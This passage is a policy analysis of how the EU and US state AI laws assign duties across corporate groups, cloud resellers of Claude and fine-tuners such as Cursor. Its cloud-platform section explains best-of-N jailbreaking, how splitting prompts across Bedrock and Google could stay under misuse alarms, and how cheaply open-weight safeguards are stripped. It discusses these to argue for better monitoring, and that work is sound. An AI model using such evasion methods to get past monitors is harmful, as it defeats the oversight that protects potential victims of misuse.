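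So even this very broad reading started from a company's role. The Commission identified the service, found the company that ran it and then followed control up to the owners, but not across to sister companies. The list includes X.AI Holdings because it owned X, but omits the lab that trains Grok. If the Commission reasons the same way about the sexualised images, it could now add SpaceX as a parent, but to reach the lab it would have to show that the lab helps to provide X.

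The group's size made no difference to the amount. A DSA fine can't exceed 6% of the provider's worldwide turnover, which the Commission took to mean the turnover of everything Musk controls. X supplied a figure only for X Holdings, and the published decision omits it. But the Commission also said that the three fines together came to no more than 6% of X Holdings' turnover alone, which is enough to work out a minimum:

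```
€120 million / 0.06  =  €2 billion
```

The Commission could therefore have imposed the same fines without counting a single rocket launch.

### The appeals

*X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court* (Brandstätter and Crofts, 2026) reports that Musk and the companies filed three actions at the EU's General Court, which registered them on February 16, 2026. The Dublin company and X Holdings filed one together, Musk filed another, and X.AI Holdings filed the third. By then X.AI Holdings had changed from a corporation into a limited liability company, so its name no longer matched the one in the decision.

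EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) lists X.AI Holdings' eight arguments. The company argues that the Commission had never formally told it that it was subject to the DSA's rules for very large platforms, and that "provider" can't cover everybody with a shareholding link to the company that runs the service. It also argues that the Commission shouldn't make it answer for other companies' conduct unless someone has misused the corporate form, which is roughly the rule American courts apply before they pierce the corporate veil.

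X.AI Holdings' best argument may be its narrowest, that the Commission fined it for a period before it existed. The Commission found that the breaches lasted at least 27 months, and X.AI Holdings had owned X for only about eight of them. If the court accepts this argument, it could reduce what X.AI Holdings owes without changing the others' liability.

The US government applied in September to intervene on the side of Musk and X. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects that the Commission ignored the corporate veil and "implicated entirely separate and unrelated American corporate entities". The first objection is serious. The second fits the 2024 "Musk Group" much better than the final decision, which fined only Musk and companies in X's chain of ownership. The department also says that the Commission based the fine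 on the turnover of Musk's whole group, but the words it quotes come from a passage explaining that the fine was below the maximum.

A Commission spokesman said the next day that the Commission was ready to defend its position in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). X has meanwhile started to comply. In July the Commission approved X's plan for correcting some of the breaches (MediaPost, *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*, 2026).

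Winning would help the Commission only a little under the AI Act. X argued that the DSA uses "provider" where competition law uses "undertaking". The Commission could answer that the DSA doesn't define "provider" and takes its definition of turnover from EU merger law, which counts the whole undertaking. The AI Act, by contrast, defines "provider", and its article on fines for model providers has no such definition of turnover.

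### The revenue test before and after each merger

The two mergers changed who owned xAI but not whether it would count as a large frontier developer, because the $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue and Musk controlled X, xAI and SpaceX all along. In 2024, X's Irish company told the Commission that it believed Musk controlled SpaceX, xAI, Neuralink and The Boring Company.

| Situation | Year that counts | xAI's own revenue | Revenue with X | Over $500 million? |
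|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Before xAI bought X | 2024 | About $100 million | About $2.6 billion | Only with affiliates |
| After xAI bought X | 2025 | Not published separately | $3.2 billion | Yes |
| After SpaceX bought xAI | 2025 | Not published separately | $3.2 billion, plus SpaceX's other revenue | Yes |

The first row is hypothetical, because California's law took effect between the two mergers. The $100 million is an estimate from Asplund's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*. The $3.2 billion is SpaceX's figure for its AI division, which includes X, and was about 22% higher than the year before, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. That increase implies about $2.6 billion for 2024, which is consistent with the €2 billion minimum for X Holdings.

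The first row shows why the affiliate clause is useful. On its own revenue, xAI would have looked like a small company and avoided the heavier duties, although its owner was one of the richest people in the world and it could reach hundreds of millions of people through X. A test that counted only xAI's own subsidiaries would have excluded X's revenue even after the 2025 merger, because the merger made X a sister company rather than a subsidiary.

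Since the SpaceX deal, revenue has clearly been high enough to meet the test. SpaceX took in $7.81 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, including $2.56 billion from AI, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The test counts all kinds of revenue, so it would also include the $15 billion a year that Anthropic, a rival lab, has agreed to pay SpaceX for access to its data centres.

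### Whose safety framework covers Grok

xAI (2025) dated its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework December 31, 2025, the day before California's law took effect. xAI (2026) issued a new version on June 30, 2026, which uses terms from the EU's Code of Practice. It was still in xAI's name, although SpaceX had owned the lab for almost five months and Musk had said in May that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company", as China Daily (2026) reported.

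Musk may have been describing a change of brand. In August, Swift still called xAI a subsidiary of SpaceX, and Banks (2026) described SpaceXAI the same way. If the lab is still a separate company, it remains the frontier developer and has to follow the framework that bears its old name. In that case, SpaceX doesn't have to follow the framework or keep the promises xAI made at the Seoul summit.

Dissolving the lab would change this. If the lab merged into SpaceX, SpaceX would normally acquire the lab's models and assume its obligations. If SpaceX instead took over the lab's researchers and chips and began training the next Grok, SpaceX would itself become a frontier developer and need its own framework.

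SpaceX already talks about Grok as its own product. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) said that training for Grok 5 would use "the entire corpus of SpaceX data". Supplying data doesn't by itself make SpaceX the developer, but parent company executives who decide what goes into a training run come close to operating the facility in the sense of *Bestfoods*. The data could also change the risks, since a model trained on 25 years of rocket engineering might be useful to somebody building missiles. There was little reason to consider that risk when writing a framework for a chatbot company.

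According to Peers in *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor*, SpaceXAI and Cursor jointly introduced Grok 4.5 in July, before SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor. If Cursor's engineers helped train the model, two separately owned companies may have been its developers for a few weeks. Cursor's team has since joined SpaceXAI to work on Grok, so SpaceXAI's framework should cover that work. It is less clear whether the framework covers any model Cursor trains under its own name.

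Before SpaceX went public, several nonprofits worried about the lab's safety work wrote an open letter about the combined company. Page Hedley, who co-wrote it, told WIRED that xAI's safety practices were the worst of any frontier developer's "nearly across the board". *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that after the listing, an investor group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX's filing omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders. Both complaints concerned SpaceX, which has the money and power to improve the lab's safety work but hasn't put its name on the framework.

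## Models sold through cloud platforms and resellers

Musk controls both the lab that trains Grok and the network where many people use it. Anthropic has no such owner, and many businesses use its Claude models through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google or Microsoft. All three companies also supply Anthropic with computing power and own minority stakes in it, but they do very different amounts of safety work on its models.

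### Who does what on each platform

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude through Bedrock, Google Cloud through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), and Microsoft through Foundry, which is part of Azure.

Anthropic has its strictest rules for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three versions of Mythos, which only approved partners can use, and three of Fable, which is on general sale. Each Fable model is a Mythos model with extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. For Fable in late 2026, the work was divided like this, except for customers with special terms:

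| | Direct from Anthropic | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who contracts with the customer | Anthropic | Anthropic and AWS | Anthropic and Google | Anthropic and Microsoft |
| Who hosts the weights | Anthropic, partly on rented machines | AWS | Google | Microsoft or Anthropic, but Anthropic runs the model |
| Who can read prompts and answers | Anthropic | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
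| Who looks for patterns of misuse | Anthropic | AWS | Google and Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who can cut off a customer | Anthropic | AWS or Anthropic | Google or Anthropic | Microsoft or Anthropic |
| Who must report a critical safety incident under the US state laws | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |

A customer that uses Claude on Amazon Bedrock has a contract with AWS for its account and another with Anthropic for Claude. Customers in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area contract with Anthropic's Irish company, and all others with Anthropic PBC in the United States. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic as the seller of Claude, but AWS as the seller of the Qwen models that Alibaba trains.

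AWS keeps each developer's models in a separate account that the developer can't enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Google also hosts Claude on its own platform. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic can't access customers' prompts or answers on either platform unless the customer uses a Covered Model. So Anthropic, which knows its models best, can't see how customers use most Claude models on these two platforms.

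For Covered Models, Anthropic requires 30 days of prompts and answers to be available for safety checks. On Bedrock, these checks have moved from Anthropic to AWS. InfoQ reported in *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) that customers who wanted Fable 5 in June 2026 had to let AWS send this data to Anthropic, where people could review it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS now keeps the data for up to 30 days, its staff may review it, and Anthropic receives none of it. The old data-sharing setting still exists but no longer shares anything.

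According to Google Cloud, Google keeps logs of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and both Google and Anthropic run automated tools on them. Customers must turn on log sharing with Anthropic before they can use Fable 5, and some must also first answer Google Cloud's questions about their company and how they plan to use the model. Google then sends Anthropic the logs in real time.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* instead states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs on Google's servers, or one account may be out of date. The table follows Google's account because it is more detailed and fits Anthropic's contract, which allows Anthropic to review the data.

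On Foundry, Microsoft handles sign-in and billing. Anthropic runs the model and processes the data, even when the customer chooses to host the model on Azure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Automatic safeguards can send flagged content from Azure to Anthropic's safety staff, InfoQ (2026) reported, citing Microsoft's documentation.

The last row of the table is the same for every platform because Anthropic trained the model. This works badly on Bedrock. Suppose somebody steals Fable's weights from AWS's servers and uses them in an attack that kills someone. AWS would probably discover the theft first, but New York's 72-hour reporting period wouldn't start until Anthropic learned of it.

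AWS may have promised to tell Anthropic about such incidents, but the contract between them isn't public. AWS's terms with its customers do allow it to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the authorities, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms.

### Why ownership doesn't divide the work

None of the three cloud companies is Anthropic's parent, so a rule based on control would not cover any of them. A law could extend "control" to large minority investors, but it would then treat all three alike. AWS runs Fable and keeps the logs, while Microsoft does neither, and this difference is unrelated to the size of their stakes.

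Microsoft is also a customer. In June 2026 it restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the 30-day retention rule, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. It therefore had doubts about a safety measure that applied to its cloud customers.

A rule that assigns duties by role works better, but "cloud company" is too broad a role. If a law required "the host" to keep logs, Microsoft and Anthropic could dispute which of them hosts a model that Anthropic runs on Azure's machines. The duty should fall on whoever operates the model, which means AWS on Bedrock, Google on its own platform and Anthropic on Foundry.

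AWS also sells Claude through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic processes customers' data outside AWS, as ConductAtlas (2026) recorded in May. Two AWS customers can therefore use the same model but have different companies monitoring them for misuse.

### A customer who uses two platforms

Anthropic wants 30 days of data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets past the safeguards. Suppose each version has a 1% chance of working, independent of the others:

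```
Chance that at least one of 250 versions works:  1 - 0.99^250  =  92%
Chance that at least one of 500 versions works:  1 - 0.99^500  =  99%
```

When one customer sends hundreds of versions of the same request, a filter that checks each prompt separately would block nearly all of them, but at least one would probably get through. Somebody has to notice the repeated attempts.

Suppose the monitoring systems raise an alarm at 400 similar prompts, and an attacker sends 250 through Bedrock and 250 through Google. AWS sees only the first 250, and Google and Anthropic see only the second 250, so there is no alarm. If AWS still sent its data to Anthropic, as it did in June, Anthropic could see all 500 prompts.

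An attacker can also split a job across platforms so that each part looks harmless. They might use a model on Amazon Bedrock to find a flaw in a hospital's software and one on Google's cloud to write code that exploits that kind of flaw. Security staff make both kinds of request every day, so only the combination looks like preparation for an attack.

The gap is mostly on Bedrock. If the attacker used Google and Foundry, Anthropic could see both halves, but it would still have to work out that the two accounts belonged to the same person. The gap on Bedrock is wider for older models such as Claude Opus 4.8, because AWS doesn't keep the prompts at all.

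The companies could close some of this gap without sharing whole prompts. For one of its own models, Google makes "anonymized shingles" from customers' logs. A shingle is a short, overlapping piece of text, and two documents that share many shingles are probably near copies. If AWS and Google made shingles in the same way, they could compare them and find the attacker's 500 similar prompts. This wouldn't catch the attacker who splits a job, because the parts have little text in common. To catch that attacker, AWS would have to tell Anthropic which customers it had flagged and why.

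In September 2026, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets its most trusted customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems still look for misuse, but the alerts go to the customer, and nobody at Anthropic has to read anything, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

Sending alerts to the customer helps a bank catch a thief who is using an employee's lost password, but it works badly if the customer is misusing the model, because the alert goes to the culprit. Anthropic limits this risk by choosing which customers are eligible for reduced monitoring, and it can withdraw permission to use Fable without data retention if it finds misuse.

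### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had been released three days earlier. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). An official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

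Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, and thought this was a poor reason to recall the model. It obeyed anyway and turned off both models for every customer, including Americans.

The order was addressed to Anthropic, which didn't mention similar letters to the cloud companies in its statement. Anthropic ran the models on Foundry, so it could presumably turn them off there itself. AWS and Google ran the models on Bedrock and Google's platform, so Anthropic would have needed their cooperation. If the order bound only Anthropic, it would have had to use its private contracts with them to make them cooperate. A cloud company that knew about the order would have been reckless to ignore it, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on the company's prudence.

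Anthropic didn't say separately when access ended on the cloud platforms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), updated almost exactly 24 hours after the letter arrived, reported that Anthropic had shut off access for all customers. If that included customers on the cloud platforms, the withdrawal there took a day at most.

The deployment chain probably explains why Americans lost access too. Anthropic's contract lets Bedrock customers build Claude into products for their own users. If a hospital used one of those products, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every nurse there to exclude only foreign nationals. Neither Anthropic nor AWS would know this, and the hospital might know it only for its own staff. No company in the chain could carry out the order as written, but Anthropic could comply by turning off the models for everyone.

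The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access returned on July 1, about 19 days after the order. Under the Bedrock terms, Anthropic isn't liable for losses from a suspension, so a company that had built a product on Fable 5 had to bear its own losses.

### Customers with owners in unsupported regions

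Anthropic also uses an ownership test to decide who may buy its models. It doesn't offer Claude in some places, including China. Until September 2025, a Chinese company could avoid this restriction by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic then announced that it would refuse any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, "directly or indirectly", by companies with headquarters in such a region.

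The restriction also applies on Bedrock, because the customer's contract with Anthropic includes Anthropic's policy on supported regions. Anthropic can ask customers to verify their identity and can suspend those that break the policy.

The word "indirectly" leaves room for argument. Suppose a company in Shanghai owns 60% of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60% of a software firm in Germany:

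```
Shanghai company   -- 60% -->  Singapore holding company
Singapore company  -- 60% -->  German software firm

Multiply the shares:   0.60 × 0.60  =  36%   (below 50%, so Anthropic can sell)
Test each tier:        60%, then 60%         (both above 50%, so Anthropic must refuse)
```

Multiplying the ownership stakes, as in the equity share approach to emissions, gives the Shanghai company's share of the German firm's profit, which is only 36%. Testing each tier separately shows that the Shanghai company still controls the German firm, because it can choose the Singapore company's board, which can choose the German firm's board.

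Multiplying can also give the stricter answer. Suppose the Shanghai company owns 40% of the German firm directly and 40% of the Singapore company, which owns the other 60% of the firm:

| | Multiply the shares | Test each tier |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of a company that owns 60% | 36%, so Anthropic can sell | Majority at both tiers, so Anthropic must refuse |
| 40% directly, plus 40% of a company that owns 60% | 40% + 24% = 64%, so Anthropic must refuse | Only the direct 40% counts, so Anthropic can sell |

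In the second case, the Shanghai company gets most of the profit but may be unable to direct the firm, because somebody else may control the Singapore company.

Testing each tier fits Anthropic's rule better, since the rule is mainly about control. Anthropic was worried that a government could force a company's owners to hand over data or help its intelligence services, and a government can get less from an owner who can't give orders to the subsidiary. US financial sanctions also work tier by tier. If a sanctioned person owns half of one company and that company owns half of another, the sanctions cover both. Sanctions apply at 50% ownership or more, whereas Anthropic's rule applies only above 50%, so a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a German company would pass Anthropic's numerical test but could still fail the broader test of control.

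To apply the rule, a reseller would need to know:

- every company above the customer, up to the top of the group
- each owner's share, and its votes if they differ from its share
- where each owner has its headquarters
- whether several owners from unsupported regions together hold more than half
- any later change in these facts

A cloud company normally has a customer's billing address and payment method, which would show that the customer in the example is German. The holding company's records in Singapore might show the Shanghai owner, but someone would have to look them up. Anthropic could make the rule much easier to apply by publishing a worked example and requiring customers to declare their owners.

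A reseller's customers may never have agreed to the cloud company's terms. For the most advanced models from other developers, Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires resellers to put equivalent duties in those customers' contracts and give Google the right to enforce them. But these duties concern the logging and review of prompts, so they don't reveal who owns the customer. On Bedrock, customers can't resell Claude unless Anthropic expressly approves.

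### Whether cloud companies should have duties of their own

AWS staff review prompts only when the model's developer requires it, however capable the model is. Competition could weaken these checks, because developers that don't require review will be more attractive to customers who dislike being watched. Developers that publish their weights for anyone to download may not be able to require review at all.

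Google's terms for its own models are another reason to want a common rule. When customers use Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Astra, the addendum lets Google's staff read prompts where necessary. Google logs prompts to the "Cyber Permissive" version of its own Gemini 4 Argon model, but by default it has no right to have people read prompts from customers with a negotiated master agreement. The difference probably exists because Anthropic and OpenAI asked for human review, but it lets Google monitor some customers more closely when they use a competitor's model than when they use Cyber Permissive.

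A cloud company can also see misuse that is split across different developers' models. If an attacker plans a break-in with Claude and writes the code with GPT Astra, both on Google Cloud, Anthropic sees only the planning and OpenAI only the code, while Google has both. Google can also close the attacker's whole account, including any servers rented for the break-in, whereas Anthropic can only cut off access to Claude.

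Customers object mostly over privacy, many with good reason. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain patients' reports of side effects. InfoQ quoted a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, had banned Claude on Foundry because of how it handled data. Stricter monitoring could also reduce safety if it persuades customers to run open models themselves, because nobody else would see any misuse.

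A cloud company can meet a duty to look for misuse without letting its employees read everything. Automated systems can check all the logs, and people can read only what the systems flag. The customer can hold the encryption keys or do the first review itself, as under Anthropic's new safeguards, as long as someone else is told about any alert the customer doesn't resolve.

The cloud companies could object that a second set of checks would be wasteful because the developer already screens for misuse. That is true on Foundry, where Anthropic does this work for Claude. Requiring Microsoft to build its own monitoring would add cost and give another group of people access to private data. On Bedrock, though, only AWS is in a position to look for patterns of misuse, so requiring it to do so would not duplicate anyone's work. The law could require the company that operates the model to monitor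 for misuse unless a published agreement gives the job to the developer. Customers and regulators would then know which company is responsible for monitoring.

The cloud companies' best reply is that they don't know what makes a particular model dangerous. Anthropic has tested how Fable could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. An AWS reviewer who sees a question about growing a virus may not be able to tell whether a student asked it or whether Fable's answer gave real help. A cloud company that offers dozens of developers' models can't repeat every developer's tests, and a law requiring it to would probably lead it to offer fewer models, mostly from the largest labs.

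This is a good reason not to make cloud companies evaluate models, but a much weaker reason to excuse them from keeping logs, telling the developer about serious incidents and cutting off a customer or a model when a regulator orders it. AWS didn't need to assess Fable's safeguards to turn the model off in June. To help cloud companies monitor use, the developer can supply filters and descriptions of the attacks it is worried about, and the law could require it to. If Anthropic knew Fable could help with a kind of attack and didn't warn AWS, Anthropic should be responsible for AWS's failure to spot it.

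## Products built on another company's model

Some companies build on another company's model and sell the result under their own name, unlike Bedrock and Google Cloud, which offer Anthropic's Claude under its original name. Cursor, the coding tool that SpaceX bought in August 2026, did this with Kimi, a Chinese model, and Apple agreed in January 2026 to base its own models on Google's Gemini. A law that puts duties on whoever trained a model is hard to apply in these cases, because two companies may each have done part of the training.

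### What Cursor disclosed about Composer

Cursor's developer, Anysphere, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. The company told customers that it had further trained an existing base model, but did not say whose. Within hours, an independent developer found an internal name in Cursor's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it.

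Cursor then confirmed the discovery. Co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an "authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's customers, however, had been using a Chinese model without knowing it.

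| Model | Released | Base model | How much of the training Cursor added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | About three quarters of the pretraining |
| Composer 2.5 | May 18, 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 85% of the computation |
| A much larger model | Still in training | None | All of it, with SpaceXAI |

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) attributes the first figure, roughly a quarter for the base's share, to Cursor employee Lee Robinson. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) gives the May release date. Cursor's *Composer* page gives the other details and names Kimi.

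The product's name has become a less helpful guide to the underlying model since Cursor became Grok Build on November 30 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Somebody who chooses Composer 2.5 in Grok Build could reasonably assume that it is a version of Grok, but it is Kimi K2.5 with a lot of extra training.

Ten days earlier, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party had warned about this kind of renaming. A company can download a model once, adapt it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The committees also examined Airbnb and DoorDash, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight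 models because of "geopolitical risk".

### What the extra training changed

According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5. Cursor chose the base model by comparing candidates on how well they predicted its own code, what they knew about coding, how well they tracked a program's state and how efficiently they ran. It then trained Kimi K2.5 on a large dataset of mostly code, and then on realistic coding tasks with rewards for good solutions.

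This raised the score on Cursor's internal benchmark from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7.

A model that is much better at writing software may also be better at attacking it, so any hacking tests that Moonshot ran on Kimi K2.5 could underestimate Composer 2's hacking ability. The main text of Cursor's report describes tests of how the model handles vague requests, instructions, interruptions and questions where it shouldn't edit any code, but no test of whether it could help an attacker. Cursor may have run such tests without publishing them. In August 2026, it announced an outside certification for the security and reliability of its agents (Cursor, 2026).

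Cursor also keeps changing Composer after release. It trains the model on customers' interactions and releases improved versions several times a day. A few hundred days of updates might together justify a full round of safety tests, even if no single day's update would. The state laws require a large frontier developer to explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. If those laws applied to Composer, Cursor would have to explain how it makes that decision.

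They probably don't, because Composer 2.5 seems to be too small. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters at a time, and Moonshot trained it and its predecessor on about 30 trillion tokens in all:

```
Kimi K2.5:          6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion  =  about 6 × 10^24
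Composer 2.5:       6 × 10^24 / 0.15              =  about 4 × 10^25
Cursor's addition:  4 × 10^25 × 0.85              =  about 3.4 × 10^25
```

This estimate is rough, but it would have to be too low by a factor of 2.5 for Composer 2.5 to reach the state threshold of 10^26. The larger model will use ten times as much computation in total, about 4 × 10^26, which is about four times the threshold.

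### Who counts as the developer when two companies train

Suppose Elm, a fictional lab in Singapore, trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Fir, a software company in New York, downloads the model, trains it for another 10^25 operations and sells the result.

New York's definitions, as published by the New York State Senate, use the same words as California's. A frontier *model* is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A frontier *developer* is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least that much computing power to train it.

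```
Elm's original training:  2.0 × 10^26
Fir's further training:   0.1 × 10^26
The modified model:       2.1 × 10^26   (a frontier model)
Fir's own computation:    0.1 × 10^26   (a tenth of the threshold)
```

So Fir sells a frontier model but isn't a frontier developer. The attorney general could reply that the definition of a developer refers to the law's method of counting a model's computation, which includes the original run, so Elm's 2 × 10^26 should count toward Fir's total. But Fir has a much stronger argument, because it didn't use that computing power. If the original developer's computation counted, the words about what a person "has used" would have no effect, and a student who spent $20 fine-tuning Elm's model would become a frontier developer.

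The counting rule does cover a lab that trains a model in stages. If Elm had used 8 × 10^25 operations on its base model and later added 3 × 10^25 itself, it would be over the threshold and couldn't claim that each stage was a separate model.

A worse gap arises when two companies share the training. If Elm uses 9 × 10^25 operations and Fir adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the finished model a frontier model. Neither company has used 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer and nobody has to publish a report about the model. New York and Illinois could treat the two companies as one person if they had planned the training together, but that argument fails if Elm put its weights online and Fir used them without Elm's knowledge.

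### When the base developer is abroad

In the original example, Elm is over the threshold by itself, but it is in Singapore and sells nothing in New York. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or run even partly in the state, wherever the developer is. When Elm puts its weights online, New Yorkers can download them. That looks like making a model available to third parties, so on paper Elm owes a transparency report.

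Enforcing this would be difficult. An American court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has a sufficient connection to the state. Elm has no office, staff or customers in New York, and offering a file that anyone in the world can download may not be enough. Even if the court accepted the case, the attorney general could fine Elm only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue. The attorney general would then have to collect the money in Singapore. Elm could also argue that the model running in New York is now Fir's.

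The result is that New York can easily reach Fir, which has no duties, and can hardly reach Elm, which has them.

Fir wouldn't have to report a critical safety incident either. It could do so voluntarily, since New York's office will take reports from the public, but the office has to review only those from frontier developers. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving "the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. Read literally, that wouldn't cover a model that deceived Fir to get around Fir's monitoring.

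### The same numbers in the EU

Under the EU's one-third rule, Fir would become the provider of the modified model only if it added more than a third of Elm's total operations, or about 6.7 × 10^25. Fir added 10^25, or 5% of Elm's total, so it does not become the provider.

Elm can't avoid the duties as easily in the EU as in New York. Once Fir sells its product in the EU, the model's provider is Elm, or Fir if Elm has excluded the EU, so one of them has the duties, though a provider in Singapore is still hard to fine. If Fir can't find out or estimate Elm's training compute, the lower fallback threshold applies, and Fir's 10^25 operations are enough to make it a provider.

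The table assumes that the base developer discloses its figure and hasn't excluded the EU:

| Base developer used | Modifier added | Frontier developer in the US states | Provider of the modified model in the EU |
|---:|---:|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 10^25 | Base developer | Base developer |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | Nobody | Base developer |
| 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | Nobody | Modifier |
| 2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Both | Modifier |
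| 6 × 10^24 (Kimi K2.5) | 3.4 × 10^25 (Composer 2.5) | Nobody | Modifier |

The states compare each company's computation with a fixed number, while the EU compares the modifier's computation with the base developer's. Because Elm's model is so large, Fir could use 6 × 10^25 operations to modify it without becoming a provider under the EU's method, even though that is six times the amount at which the EU presumes a whole model poses systemic risk.

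The EU rule works better for Composer. A company that modifies a model passes the threshold when it uses more than a third as much computation as the base model did, which is 25% of the combined total. Cursor did 85% of the computation for Composer 2.5, so it passes regardless of the rough estimate of Kimi's computation. Composer 2.5 is probably also over the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, which counts all the training behind a model, but that conclusion does depend on the estimate.

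I doubt Cursor could successfully argue that Composer isn't a general-purpose model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission excludes models that do only a specialised task, such as transcription or weather forecasting. Composer specialises in code, but it can also answer questions and write plans, and its base model can do much more.

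Like the EU's one-third rule, the state threshold is far too high to catch a company that only removes a model's safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee discusses a new open-weight model from another Chinese developer, Zhipu. An American lab reported that it could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The committee puts the cost of stripping its safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. Suppose somebody spends $3,000 on chips that rent for $2 an hour and each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

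```
$3,000 / $2                  =  1,500 hours
1,500 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14    =  about 2 × 10^21 operations
```

That is less than a tenth of the lowest threshold in the EU's guidelines for modifiers, and about one fifty-thousandth of the state threshold.

### Duties for open-weight base models

Once Moonshot has released a model's weights, it can't withdraw the copies or see what people do with them. Its newer *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion parameters and comes with instructions for running it on users' own machines. An order like the one that made Anthropic turn off Fable would achieve very little, because Moonshot could take down the download page but everyone who already had the model would keep it.

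Much of the New York law is written for developers that keep their weights private. A large developer's framework has to explain how it protects unreleased weights from theft, but this requirement doesn't cover weights that have been openly released. The rule on reporting harm from unauthorized access to weights also rarely applies to an open-weight model, because almost all access to it is authorized.

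The developer therefore has to do nearly all its safety work before release. It should test the model with its safeguards removed and with some extra training on dangerous subjects, because people will do both. Publishing the results would help companies like Cursor, which otherwise have to start from nothing. Publishing how much computation went into training the model would let them work out whether they count as providers under EU law.

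The EU exempts open-source developers from some obligations. They don't have to give technical documentation to regulators or to companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk or if its licence restricts who may use it, for instance by limiting the number of users. The House committees say some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. Developers who use those licences probably don't qualify for the exemption.

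A developer can use the licence to require credit without losing the exemption. That would be an easy way to keep a model's origin visible after someone renames it, although a person who strips safeguards for criminal purposes won't care about the licence.

Cursor's arrangement was less open than a plain download. Fireworks ran copies of the model during training and received the changed weights after every step, so it could have stopped the work if Moonshot's agreement allowed that. Fireworks, too, held Composer's weights and had to protect them.

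### What Apple and Google have said

In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next generation of Apple's models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". The models would power Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices, including a more personal version of the assistant Siri. They would run on the devices and on Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers.

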